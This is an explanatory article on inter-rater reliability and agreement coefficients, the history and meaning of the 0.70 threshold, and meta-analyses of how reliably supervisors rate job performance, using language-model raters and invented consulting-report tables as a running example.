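# The 0.70 reliability threshold, disagreement among human raters, and language models as raters

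## Reliability, agreement and validity in ratings

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters, scoring the same items independently, put them in the same order and at the same relative distances. Psychologists developed the idea for tests and rating scales, and it matters wherever raters must use judgement because there is no answer key, as in annual appraisals, essay marking, reading medical images and assessing a consultant's report. Employers and researchers commonly ask for a coefficient of at least 0.70. People who rate complex work often fall short of that, while a language model rating the same work usually gives more consistent scores. Deciding whether those scores are also better requires distinguishing between reliability, agreement and validity, which are easy to confuse.

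Suppose that two managers, A and B, at a consulting firm read the same ten reports and score each from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) without conferring. The firm also has a language model score the reports twice. The numbers are invented.

| Report | Manager A | Manager B | Model, first run | Model, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
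| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Manager B never gives a report the same score as Manager A. The model gives each report the same score every time, but its scores have no correlation with either manager's. The table does not show which of the three judges reports best.

### How a language model rates

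A language model is a program that continues text, so researchers have to give it the rating task as text. The prompt normally contains an instruction, a rubric describing what a 1, a 3 or a 5 looks like, and the report to be rated. The model replies with a rating, sometimes after a few sentences of reasoning, and a short script extracts the number. A model used this way is called a model rater or an LLM judge.

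The user can show the model two reports and ask which is better instead of asking for a score. Ranking the reports requires tallying wins over many pairs. The model's choice can depend on which report comes first, so careful users run each pair in both orders.

A language model can give the same report different scores on two runs of the same prompt. The model draws each fragment of text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature near zero, repeated runs give almost identical results. At higher settings, a report may get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Lowering the temperature or averaging several runs reduces this variation, but neither reduces the variation that would come from rewording the rubric or switching to another model.

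### Observed scores and true scores

Most of the statistics in this field rest on classical test theory, which splits every rating into two parts:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

An item's true score is the average rating it would get from all the raters in the relevant pool, say the forty managers at the firm who review reports. If report 6 has a true score of 3.4 and Manager A gives it a 4, A's error is +0.6.

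The word "true" is misleading here, because a true score describes how a certain pool of people would rate a report, not the report's quality. If a report relies on a market estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error is in an appendix that none of the forty managers reads, its true score may well be 4.5. The same report would have a different true score if the raters were forty forensic accountants.

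If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Nobody can observe T directly, but a second rater makes it possible to estimate reliability. If two managers make independent errors of the same typical size, their scores share only T, so the covariance of their scores equals Var(T) and the correlation equals the reliability of a single manager's rating. A correlation of 0.60 means that 60% of the variance in one manager's scores reflects differences in true score and 40% is error. The correlation isn't squared here, unlike when one variable is used to predict another. If both managers favor attractive charts, their errors are no longer independent, and the shared preference raises the correlation and is counted as true score.

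Reliability also depends on which reports the managers rate. If their error variance is 0.5, reliability is 0.67 for a mixed pile of reports with a true-score variance of 1.0. If the firm has already screened the reports for quality, and the true-score variance is 0.25, reliability is only 0.33, even though the managers' errors are the same size. For similar reasons, Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, treats reliability as a property of the testing situation rather than the instrument, and wants researchers to demonstrate it again in every study.

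### Reliability is not agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which raters give the same items the same scores. Raters can put items in the same order without agreeing on any score. Manager B always scores one point lower than manager A, so their scores correlate at 1.0 but their exact agreement is zero.

Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, built a similar case with three judges who rate ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. The judges' averages are 3, 5 and 7, and no two of them ever give a counsellor the same score. The reliability coefficient is 1.00 if one ignores the differences in severity and 0.18 if one counts them as error. In their reverse case, three judges keep all their scores between 3 and 5 and come within one point of each other on seven of the ten counsellors. Yet reliability is about zero, because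 the scores hardly vary from one counsellor to another. The counsellors may really have been much alike, or the judges may have used the scale badly. Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the same judges rate people who are known to differ, to help tell which explanation is right.

Which property the firm needs depends on how it uses the scores. If both managers read every report and the firm wants the best three, B's harshness doesn't affect the choice. If the managers split the reports between them, every consultant whose report B reads loses a point. Stemler makes the same distinction between "consistency" and "consensus", and allows raters to divide the work only when they have shown consensus. If the gap in severity is constant, the firm can easily correct it by adding a point to all of B's scores. This correction fails if B's scores are also less spread out than A's.

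A high percentage of agreement can be easy to reach. Many studies count two scores as agreeing if they are within one point of each other. Stemler points out that on a scale from 1 to 4, nearly every pair of scores meets this criterion, so agreement below 90% would be surprising.

Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one rater gives the same items the same scores. For a model, it means consistency across repeated runs. The ratio of variances is the same as before, but the "true score" is now the average of that one rater's repeated scores, so other raters don't affect it. In the invented table, the model's intra-rater reliability is 1.0, while its correlation with each manager is 0.

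Tinsley and Weiss reject repeat rating as evidence of inter-rater reliability because three judges could disagree completely while each stayed perfectly consistent over time. They add that a judge who rates the same recording again after a short interval may simply remember the earlier score. A model that starts each run afresh has no such memory, but it receives exactly the same words each time. A manager who rates an employee again after a month on the job does not have exactly the same information as before.

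### The coefficients

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line. It is unaffected by a constant difference in severity or a difference in spread, and it compares only two raters at a time.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a family of coefficients that can take in any number of raters. It divides the variance in scores into a part due to the reports, a part due to the raters' differing severity, and a residual. The user then has to decide whether severity is error:

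ICC for consistency = report variance / (report variance + residual variance)

ICC for agreement = report variance / (report variance + rater variance + residual variance)

According to Tinsley and Weiss, the error term should include differences in how severely judges rate when different judges rate different people, or when the researcher wants to generalise to judges outside the study. It should exclude those differences when the same judges rate everyone and the decision is based on their average rating or on ranks.

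Researchers must also choose between reporting the reliability of a single rating and that of an average. An average is more reliable because independent errors partly cancel. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.50, averaging two ratings raises reliability to 0.67 and averaging four raises it to 0.80, with smaller gains from each further rating. Reporting the higher figure is honest only if the firm will use the average. If a single manager's score will decide the matter, Tinsley and Weiss require the single-rating figure, even if the study collected several ratings.

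Cohen's kappa is for categories, such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable". Two raters who hand out labels at random will still agree some of the time, and kappa removes that part:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_c is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

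The correction can have surprising effects when one category dominates. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which two examiners judged whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding, based on its left eye.

| | Examiner 2: fit | Examiner 2: unfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: fit | 52 | 6 | 58 |
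| Examiner 1: unfit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 53 dogs out of 60, or 88%. But Examiner 1 called 97% of the dogs fit and Examiner 2 called 88% of them fit, so the agreement expected by chance is (58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60) = 0.858. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the agreed cases into 27 fit and 26 unfit, without changing the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

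Many writers call this a paradox and treat it as a defect of kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84% and kappa was 0.04. They recommend always using a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88. That advice seems too sweeping. One evaluator put all 57 trials in the "individual" category, while the other two found four and six community trials, so the data provide almost no evidence that the three could agree on which trials were community trials. Similarly, eight dogs were called unfit by at least one of the two examiners, but only one of the eight by both. If the examination is meant to find unfit dogs, the low kappa is a fair warning and the 88% is misleading. However, readers cannot compare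 kappas across studies in which the categories have very different frequencies.

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more, often in proportion to the square of the distance between the scores, so it suits ordered scales. Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the items. It works for categories, ranks or numerical scores, with any number of raters, and when some ratings are missing.

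The within-group agreement index, r_wg, takes one item at a time and compares the spread of its ratings with the spread that random scoring would produce. As O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, sets it out, the formula is

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / random variance)

where the random variance, if every point on an A-point scale is equally likely, is (A² − 1)/12. On a five-point scale that comes to 2. Managers A and B differ by one point on each report, which is a variance of 0.5, and so r_wg is 0.75 for every report. The index has the merit of showing which particular reports divide the raters. Its weak point is the baseline, since real raters seldom spread their scores evenly over the scale, and a group that merely avoids the ends will look as if it agrees. The version for scales with several questions has a further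 peculiarity. With the average variance held at 1.5, O'Neill finds that the index rises from 0.40 with two questions to 0.77 with ten, although the raters are no closer on any of them.

Applied to the ten reports, these coefficients give the following values.

| Coefficient | Managers A and B | Manager A and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | 0.00 |
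| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (numerical scores) | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| ICC for agreement, single rating | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| ICC for consistency, single rating | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| r_wg, average over reports | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The model's scores match Manager A's more closely than Manager B's do on exact agreement and unweighted kappa, but the model's scores don't help predict A's. The r_wg is 0.58 because the model gives only 3s and 4s, which are never very far from any other rating.

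Spreads like this also occur outside invented tables. In *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) applied up to 20 coefficients to each of four datasets. For an artificial dataset in which four raters judged the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the results ran from 0.04 to 0.92. They conclude that this puts the usefulness of such coefficients in serious doubt. Much of the spread, though, arises because the coefficients measure different things. The 0.92 is Finn's coefficient, which, like r_wg, compares the spread of ratings with that expected from random scoring, and the raters had used only four of the six points on the scale. The ICC for consistency on the same data was 0.16. Reporting that "reliability was 0.75" therefore means little without stating which coefficient was used, whether it concerns one rating or an average,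 and whether differences in rater severity counted as error.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended quality. It applies to a particular interpretation of the scores, so the same scores can support one interpretation and not another. For example, a model's ratings might be good enough to decide which reports a partner should read first but unfit for setting bonuses.

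Very low reliability limits validity, because scores that are mostly random error cannot track quality or anything else. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because true score theory deals with errors that vary from one rating to the next, and an error that every rater makes every time does not lower the coefficients. For example, two clerks who score consultants' reports by counting pages will agree exactly, repeat their scores a month later, and obtain an ICC of 1.00 under any definition. To defend page count as a measure of quality, their firm would need evidence from outside the ratings, such as evidence that clients who received longer reports made better decisions.

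## Where the 0.70 threshold comes from and what it means

The two clerks who count pages would meet any minimum for reliability, including the usual one of 0.70. Three fields use a minimum of 0.70, each for a different coefficient. Psychologists apply it to the reliability of tests, organisational researchers to agreement within a group, and testing companies to computer programs that score essays.

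### Nunnally's standards for tests

Researchers usually cite the second edition (1978) of *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally, as the authority for the 0.70 threshold. Nunnally's minimum depended on how the scores would be used. He accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research, when working with rough instruments can save time and energy. He considered 0.80 adequate for basic research. For important decisions that depend on a person's exact score, he wanted at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

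The standards differ because error matters more for some uses than for others. A researcher who compares the average scores of two groups of 100 people can tolerate a lot of error in each score, since most of it cancels in the average. Error affects correlations more, but the correlation found with a measure whose reliability is 0.80 is still 89% of what an error-free measure would give. When an applicant misses the pass mark by two points, the decision rests on one person's score, so the error in it isn't averaged out.

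Later researchers mostly dropped these distinctions. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, searched 11 journals for articles from 2000 to 2004 that cited Nunnally's 1978 edition. They found 90 citations, 40 of them for the 0.70 rule. Of those 40, 26 cited it for basic or applied research, where Nunnally's own figure was 0.80 or higher. Only four cited it for early-stage research or the development of a new scale, roughly the use he intended. Two mentioned it as a general convention, and the remaining eight cited it but used scales that fell short of it. Lance and colleagues conclude that a faithful citation of Nunnally would give 0.80, not 0.70, for almost all of these uses.

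Nunnally's standard for early research changed between editions of his book. Lance and colleagues report in a footnote that the first edition, from 1967, accepted a reliability of ".60 or .50" at that stage. Nunnally raised this to 0.70 in 1978 and kept it there in the 1994 edition, written with Ira Bernstein. His standards for basic research and for decisions about individuals stayed the same throughout. Lance and colleagues give no reason for the increase, and they call the 0.70 cutoff "quite arbitrary".

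Baguley (2008) blames careless citation. Early references to Nunnally's book were largely accurate, but later authors copied the reference without consulting the text, and the qualifications were lost. Eventually the rule became common knowledge and authors stopped citing a source.

Nunnally also does not specify a method of estimating reliability in the passage. Researchers often apply his figure to Cronbach's alpha, which measures consistency among the questions in a test and is a different coefficient from Krippendorff's alpha. Applying the figure to human raters is a larger step than it looks, because a questionnaire's author can usually raise its reliability at little cost by adding questions, whereas a firm that wants more reliable ratings has to pay more managers to read every report.

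### A telephone call and the cutoff for r_wg

Organisational researchers use the within-group agreement index, r_wg, to decide whether they can average individuals' answers into a group score. For example, if a department's employees largely agree about how much their manager supports them, their average answer can represent the department. The customary minimum is 0.70, and researchers who give a source for it often cite the 1984 paper in which Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf set out the index.

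Lance and colleagues found no cutoff in that paper. They traced the 0.70 figure to two other sources. One is a 1990 article by Jennifer George, which cites a personal communication from James on February 4, 1987, that Lance and colleagues describe as a telephone call. The other is a chapter James published in 1988, which uses 0.70 as the threshold for acceptable agreement in its worked examples but does not explicitly recommend it. Lance and colleagues could not find any article that cited the chapter.

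The cutoff for r_wg draws on Nunnally's figure. George pointed out that Nunnally had also given 0.70 for reliability, and at the time many researchers, including James, described r_wg as a reliability coefficient. Critics objected that it measures agreement rather than reliability. James and his co-authors accepted the point in 1993, but researchers kept using the cutoff.

An r_wg of 0.70 means that the variance among a group's ratings is 30% of what random answering would produce. On a five-point scale, random answering gives a variance of 2, so the group passes if its variance is no more than 0.6, a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Passing does not show that the raters can tell one item from another. Tinsley and Weiss's three judges, whose scores were all between 3 and 5 on a nine-point scale, would have an r_wg of at least 0.80 for every counsellor, although their reliability was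 about zero.

The strictness of the rule also depends on the baseline. The ordinary index compares the ratings with random answering, but one variant compares them with the greatest possible disagreement, in which half the raters are at each end of the scale. On a five-point scale, purely random ratings score 0.50 on this variant, and a group that scores 0.70 on it would score only 0.40 on the ordinary index.

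Lance and colleagues point out that researchers also apply the cutoff differently. Some average members' ratings within every group if the mean or median r_wg reaches 0.70, others do so if a certain percentage of groups reach 0.70, and others keep only the groups that pass. A department whose members disagree sharply could therefore be kept in one study and dropped from another, even though both use a cutoff of 0.70.

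### Machine scores and human scores

Testing companies were using programs to score essays long before general-purpose language models could do it. Developers typically train such a program to predict human ratings, then compare its scores with human ratings of other essays. David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and F. Jay Breyer proposed in 2012 that the quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70. They also proposed that machine–human agreement should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans, and that the average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

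Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain the reasoning behind the threshold, which is that at 0.70 the scoring model accounts for roughly half the variance in scores (0.70 squared is 0.49). A reliability of 0.70, however, means that 70% of the variance is true-score variance. The percentages differ because a reliability coefficient is already a square. It equals the squared correlation between observed and true scores (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2015, *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*).

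Suppose that two managers' ratings correlate at 0.70 and that their errors are independent and of the same typical size. Each manager's ratings then correlate with the true scores at √0.70, or about 0.84. A scoring program doesn't come from the same pool as the managers, so the square root of its correlation with a manager's ratings can't be read as either one's correlation with the true scores. The square of that correlation is the share of the variance in the manager's ratings that a straight-line prediction from the program's scores would capture. A correlation of 0.70 gives a share of 49%, and part of the remaining 51% may be the manager's own error.

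When the penalty is the squared distance between scores, weighted kappa equals the correlation if the two sets of scores have the same mean and the same spread, and is lower otherwise. A program that reaches a weighted kappa of 0.70 therefore has a correlation of at least 0.70.

Casabianca and colleagues work at ETS, a large American testing organisation, as did Williamson, Xi and Breyer. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) also gives 0.70 as a minimum, but for a different quantity, the proportion of variance in the human true scores that the machine's scores account for. It gives two reasons. The first is that people often use 0.70 as the minimum for human inter-rater reliability, so the machine has to meet the same standard as a human rater. The second is that Williamson and his colleagues recommended 0.70, and that testing organisations have used this or similar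 criteria without serious trouble. The first reason doesn't show that 0.70 is high enough for either people or machines, though it seems fair to hold both to the same standard. ETS also says that the value is "not immutable".

### What a reliability of 0.70 means for individual scores

The consequences of a given reliability are easier to judge than the coefficient itself. Since reliability is the true-score share of the variance, error makes up the rest, and the typical size of an error follows directly:

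standard error of measurement = SD(X) × √(1 − reliability)

At a reliability of 0.70, the standard error of measurement is √0.30, or 0.55 standard deviations. If managers' scores have a standard deviation of one point and their errors are normally distributed, a report with a true score of 3.0 will get between about 2.5 and 3.5 two-thirds of the time. About one time in fifteen, its score will be more than a full point too high or too low. Even at 0.90 the standard error is 0.32 standard deviations, and Nunnally found it "frightening" that people making decisions about individuals had to tolerate any error.

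Employers often care less about the exact score than about who did better. Take two reports at random and assume that true scores and errors both follow normal distributions. The difference between the two observed scores then correlates with the difference between the two true scores at √ρ, where ρ is the reliability. For two normal variables with means of zero and a correlation of r, the probability that they have the same sign is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, so

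probability of the true order = ½ + arcsin(√ρ)/π

A single manager with a reliability of 0.70 will put about 82% of random pairs in their true order, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The "true order" here is only the order that the whole pool of managers would give on average. The figure is 76% at a reliability of 0.52, which is about what researchers have found for one supervisor's ratings of job performance, and 90% at a reliability of 0.90. Moving from 0.52 to 0.70 puts about six more pairs in every hundred in the right order. That gain is worthwhile, but accuracy rises gradually with reliability, with no jump at 0.70.

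The 82% is an average over easy and hard pairs. If two reports have true scores two observed-score standard deviations apart, the manager will almost never reverse them. If they are half a standard deviation apart, the manager will get the order right about 74% of the time.

Errors matter most when a firm picks out a small group. Under the same assumptions, if a firm gives a bonus to the top-scoring tenth of its consultants and the scores have a reliability of 0.70, only about six in ten recipients belong to the top tenth by true score. With a reliability of 0.90, nearly eight in ten would. Most of the other recipients are good consultants who fall just outside the top tenth, so a firm might reasonably accept these errors for a small bonus. They would be harder to accept if the firm were dismissing the bottom tenth, where errors are just as common.

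### Averaging several raters

The Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average, follows from the same split into true score and error. Suppose that k managers rate each report and that their errors are independent and equally large. The average of their ratings is the true score plus the average of k errors. Averaging leaves the true-score variance alone but divides the error variance by k:

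reliability of the average = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)/k)

If a single rating has a variance of 1 and a reliability of r, then Var(T) = r and Var(E) = 1 − r. Substituting these and multiplying top and bottom by k gives

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.52, two managers reach 1.04/1.52 = 0.68 and three reach 1.56/2.04 = 0.76. A firm whose managers each fall well short of the threshold can therefore meet it by averaging three of them. To find how many raters a given target R requires, one can turn the formula round:

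k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

The last column of the table applies this to raters with a single-rating reliability of 0.52, rounding up to whole people.

| Reliability of the score | Standard error, in standard deviations | Random pairs in true order | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.69 | 76% | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 82% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 85% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 93% | 18 |

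Few firms can have nine managers read every report, let alone eighteen. Most ratings of complex work therefore cannot meet Nunnally's standard for decisions about individuals unless the firm also makes each rater more reliable through training or a better rubric.

The formula holds only to the extent that raters' errors are independent. If all the managers overrate reports with attractive charts, averaging ratings from more of them does not reduce that error.

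### Why similar people lower the coefficient

Reliability is lower for screened reports than for a mixed set because screened reports differ less, so a reliability threshold is partly a threshold for how much the people or reports being rated differ. Suppose that a firm's managers rate consultants with a reliability of 0.70. With the total variance set to 1, the true-score variance is 0.70 and the error variance is 0.30. The firm then lets go every consultant whose true score is below the median. If true scores were normally distributed, the true-score variance among those who remain is 36% of what it was, or 0.25. The managers' reliability is now 0.25/(0.25 + 0.30), or about 0.46, although their error variance has not changed.

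The firm's reliability could return to 0.70 if it hired some plainly incompetent consultants, because its consultants would then differ more in ability. Statisticians call the loss of reliability in a group of similar people "range restriction", and it is likely wherever an employer has already selected people for being good at the work.

Sijtsma and van der Ark raise a related objection to Nunnally's higher standards. They call it misguided to treat a test as precise enough for decisions about individuals because its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90. Reliability describes a group, and the relevant figure for an individual is the standard error. In the example, the standard error is 0.55 of the original standard deviation both before and after the dismissals, so each score is as precise as it was. But the remaining consultants are closer together, so the managers will put fewer pairs of them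 in the right order. The firm needs the standard error if it compares consultants with a fixed standard, and the reliability if it compares them with one another.

Reliability can also change because of the raters. Szafran (2017), in *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability*, describes two panels of six faculty members at one university who scored students' written work with the same rubric after similar training. On the five aspects of writing that both panels rated, the average ICC was 0.31 for one panel and 0.75 for the other, so the rubric would have met a minimum of 0.70 with only one of them. The two groups of students had similar ages, majors, test scores and grades, which makes a large difference in range less likely, though this is only indirect evidence. Szafran's preferred explanation is that two members of the more reliable panel argued forcefully for their ratings during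 training, which led to a productive discussion of the criteria.

### Rival cutoffs for kappa and alpha

In 1977 Richard Landis and Gary Koch divided the range of kappa into bands, calling agreement slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Klaus Krippendorff is stricter about his own coefficient, alpha. He advises researchers to rely on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. Szafran lists Krippendorff among the sources for a minimum of 0.70, which suggests that the confusion over Nunnally was not unique. Szafran also notes that some authors would allow tentative conclusions at 0.50 or even 0.40 for other coefficients.

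A value of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" to Landis and Koch, too low for Williamson and his colleagues, and too low even for a tentative conclusion by Krippendorff's rule. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, tested a program that scored pupils' explanations in science. They call the choice of a threshold for kappa "rather arbitrary". They used Landis and Koch's bands instead of the 0.70 minimum because their test questions served low-stakes purposes and the bands make finer distinctions. They describe the program's agreement with human raters as moderate to good, "good" being their name for the band from 0.61 to 0.80. Agreement in the moderate band would have failed the 0.70 minimum. Even so, they judged that the program could not replace human raters.

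The number of categories also affects whether raters reach the threshold. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two people judged whether a language model had recovered the correct answer to a question after the researchers altered its internal workings. Their kappa was 0.68 with two categories and 0.54 with five. Ordinary kappa tends to fall as categories are added because exact matches become harder. Quadratic weighted kappa tends to rise, and ETS suggests a somewhat lower threshold for short scales, such as 0 to 2. How evenly cases are spread across the categories also matters, as it did for the examiners who judged dogs' eyes.

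### What a threshold can decide

Baguley objects to all such cutoffs because they turn a continuous quantity into a yes or a no, and then use the same dividing line in every situation. But an employer eventually has to decide whether to use a set of ratings, and setting a minimum in advance keeps anyone from choosing one to suit the results. ETS wants everyone with an interest in a scoring system to agree on the thresholds before the evaluation for this reason.

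The right threshold depends on the use. ETS treats thresholds as checkpoints that contribute to a wider judgement, and gives two examples, both using the proportion of variance in human true scores that the machine accounts for. It suggests 0.75 for a test with serious consequences that has only two writing tasks, each scored by averaging a human rating and a machine score. It sets 0.80 for a test with limited consequences that uses machine scores alone. The test with limited consequences gets the higher threshold because there is less other evidence for its scores. Its scoring model is complex and hard to interpret, whereas the writing test's scoring program has been researched for years and uses features clearly connected to good writing.

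Some thresholds are based on what has happened when reliability fell below them. ETS has found that when the weighted kappa between human raters is under 0.60, the programs it trains on their ratings are nearly always too inaccurate to use. That is a better reason for a cutoff than custom, though it applies only to that kind of program and purpose. An employer could set a similar threshold by deciding how many wrong bonuses or dismissals it would accept and calculating the reliability that requires.

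A reliability coefficient from a small sample is often too imprecise to show whether the raters' true reliability is above or below 0.70. If two managers rate 50 reports and their scores correlate at 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82. That result is not good evidence that they are more reliable than a pair who reached 0.68.

Discarding scores that disagree can also raise a coefficient without improving the ratings. At Szafran's university, a third rater scored an essay whenever the first two differed by more than one point, and the university usually discarded the score furthest from the other two. This affected only 11% to 16% of the less reliable panel's essays, depending on the aspect of writing. The university then calculated reliability from the remaining scores and reported an average of 0.67 for that panel, but the original pairs of ratings gave 0.31. When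 Szafran applied the same procedure to random numbers, the average coefficient was 0.64. A third rater may well give the student a fairer score, but reliability has to be calculated from the original ratings.

A measure can meet any reliability threshold and still measure the wrong thing. In the 1994 edition, Nunnally and Bernstein added a warning never to switch to a less valid measure merely because it is more reliable. An employer might replace managers whose ratings have an inter-rater reliability of 0.52 with a language model whose ratings have an intra-rater reliability of 0.95, because only the model's figure is above 0.70. But the two figures measure different kinds of reliability, and neither shows whether the model's ratings are more valid than the managers'.

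## How far human raters agree on job performance and expert work

The reliability of 0.52 for one supervisor's ratings comes from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) averaged 40 correlations between supervisors who had rated the same employees, 14,650 in all. In more recent meta-analyses, the average is nearer 0.65. Evidence on expert work, such as research papers and financial analyses, is scarcer, and most of it shows less agreement.

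### Supervisors, colleagues and subordinates

Supervisors agree with themselves much more than with each other. When one supervisor rated the same employees on two occasions, Viswesvaran and colleagues found that the ratings correlated at 0.81 on average, though this figure rests on only 12 coefficients. A single supervisor's answers to the different questions on a form were also consistent, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Inter-rater reliability was lower than intra-rater reliability in every comparison they made. A language model's consistency across repeated runs is a form of intra-rater reliability, so the comparable human figure is 0.81, not the 0.52 found between different supervisors.

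Conway and Huffcutt (1997), in *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings*, found a similar average reliability for supervisors' ratings, 0.50, and lower averages for ratings by colleagues (0.37) and subordinates (0.30). Supervisors' ratings correlated at 0.34 with colleagues' ratings, and at only 0.22 with employees' ratings of themselves.

The correlation of 0.34 between supervisors' and colleagues' ratings is low partly because both sets of ratings contain so much error. Even if the two groups judged the same thing, ratings with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.37 would correlate at only about √(0.50 × 0.37), or 0.43. From comparisons like this, Conway and Huffcutt conclude that different kinds of rater see performance somewhat differently. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2002), in *The Moderating Influence of Job Performance Dimensions*, give less importance to the rater's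 position. In their data, raters from the same level of an organisation disagreed as much as raters from different levels.

### Why the newer average is higher

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combined 132 independent samples and found an average reliability of 0.65. This is higher than the 1996 average partly because the two analyses weighted studies differently. The 1996 analysis weighted each study by its number of employees, so its average depended mostly on one study, Rothstein (1990), which covered 9,975 people at 79 companies and supplied about two-thirds of all the employees.

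Weighting by size works well if every study is estimating the same number. If reliability really differs from one company to another, a huge study measures its own companies very precisely but reveals little about the rest. Zhou and colleagues used weights that allow for both sampling error and real differences between studies. In general form, such a weight is

weight = 1 / (sampling variance + between-study variance)

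Suppose that reliability varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that two studies both find 0.50, one with 100 employees and the other with 10,000. Weighting by sample size gives the larger study 100 times the weight of the smaller one. The sampling variances are about 0.0057 and 0.00006. Adding the between-study variance of 0.01 to each, and weighting by the inverse of the total, reduces that ratio to 1.6.

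The newer averages seem to reflect a different set of studies as well as different weights. A separate collection of European studies also averaged 0.52, so Rothstein's data alone do not explain the older figure. A later collection of 224 samples averaged 0.56 for overall performance, even when the samples were weighted by size.

Zhou and colleagues advise against using their overall average of 0.65, and recommend a figure for the type of job in question or one from the organisation itself. Reliability was 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for other jobs, so the average describes neither group well. Personnel psychologists use these figures to estimate how well a hiring test would predict performance if the ratings had no error. They divide the test's correlation with the ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If a test correlates at 0.25 with ratings of managers, the corrected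 correlation is 0.33 with the managerial figure and 0.31 with the overall average.

### Which supervisors, and for what purpose

Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, also arrived at 0.65, but they included only the 22 samples in which every rater supervised the employee directly. Many earlier studies compared a direct supervisor's ratings with those of someone further away, such as a more senior leader, and Speer and colleagues argue that this underestimates the reliability of direct supervisors. A company whose second rating comes from a department head who seldom sees the employee should therefore expect less agreement.

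Supervisors also agree less when the ratings have consequences. Speer and colleagues found an average of 0.67 for ratings collected for research and 0.60 for those collected in ordinary operations. The gap was wider in the collection of 224 samples, with 0.61 for research and 0.45 for administrative purposes such as pay and promotion. An average drawn mainly from research ratings may therefore overstate the reliability of an employer's annual appraisals.

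The rating form makes a smaller difference. Among research ratings in the same collection, forms with several questions were more reliable than a single overall question by about 0.07, after a correction for range restriction. There were too few administrative ratings for the same comparison. Supervisors agreed more about overall performance (0.56) than about how well employees carried out their core tasks (0.47), so a more specific question did not by itself produce more agreement.

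Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, call 0.65 the best current estimate. Sackett also co-wrote the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, so the endorsement is not independent, but the article adds evidence from other data. It was a reply to Foster and colleagues, who argued that hiring tests can predict only about 25% of the variance in performance ratings. That 25% is the variance shared across supervisors, peers and subordinates, and across every aspect of performance. Sackett, Putka and Hoffman object that two supervisors can agree about something real that peers never see.

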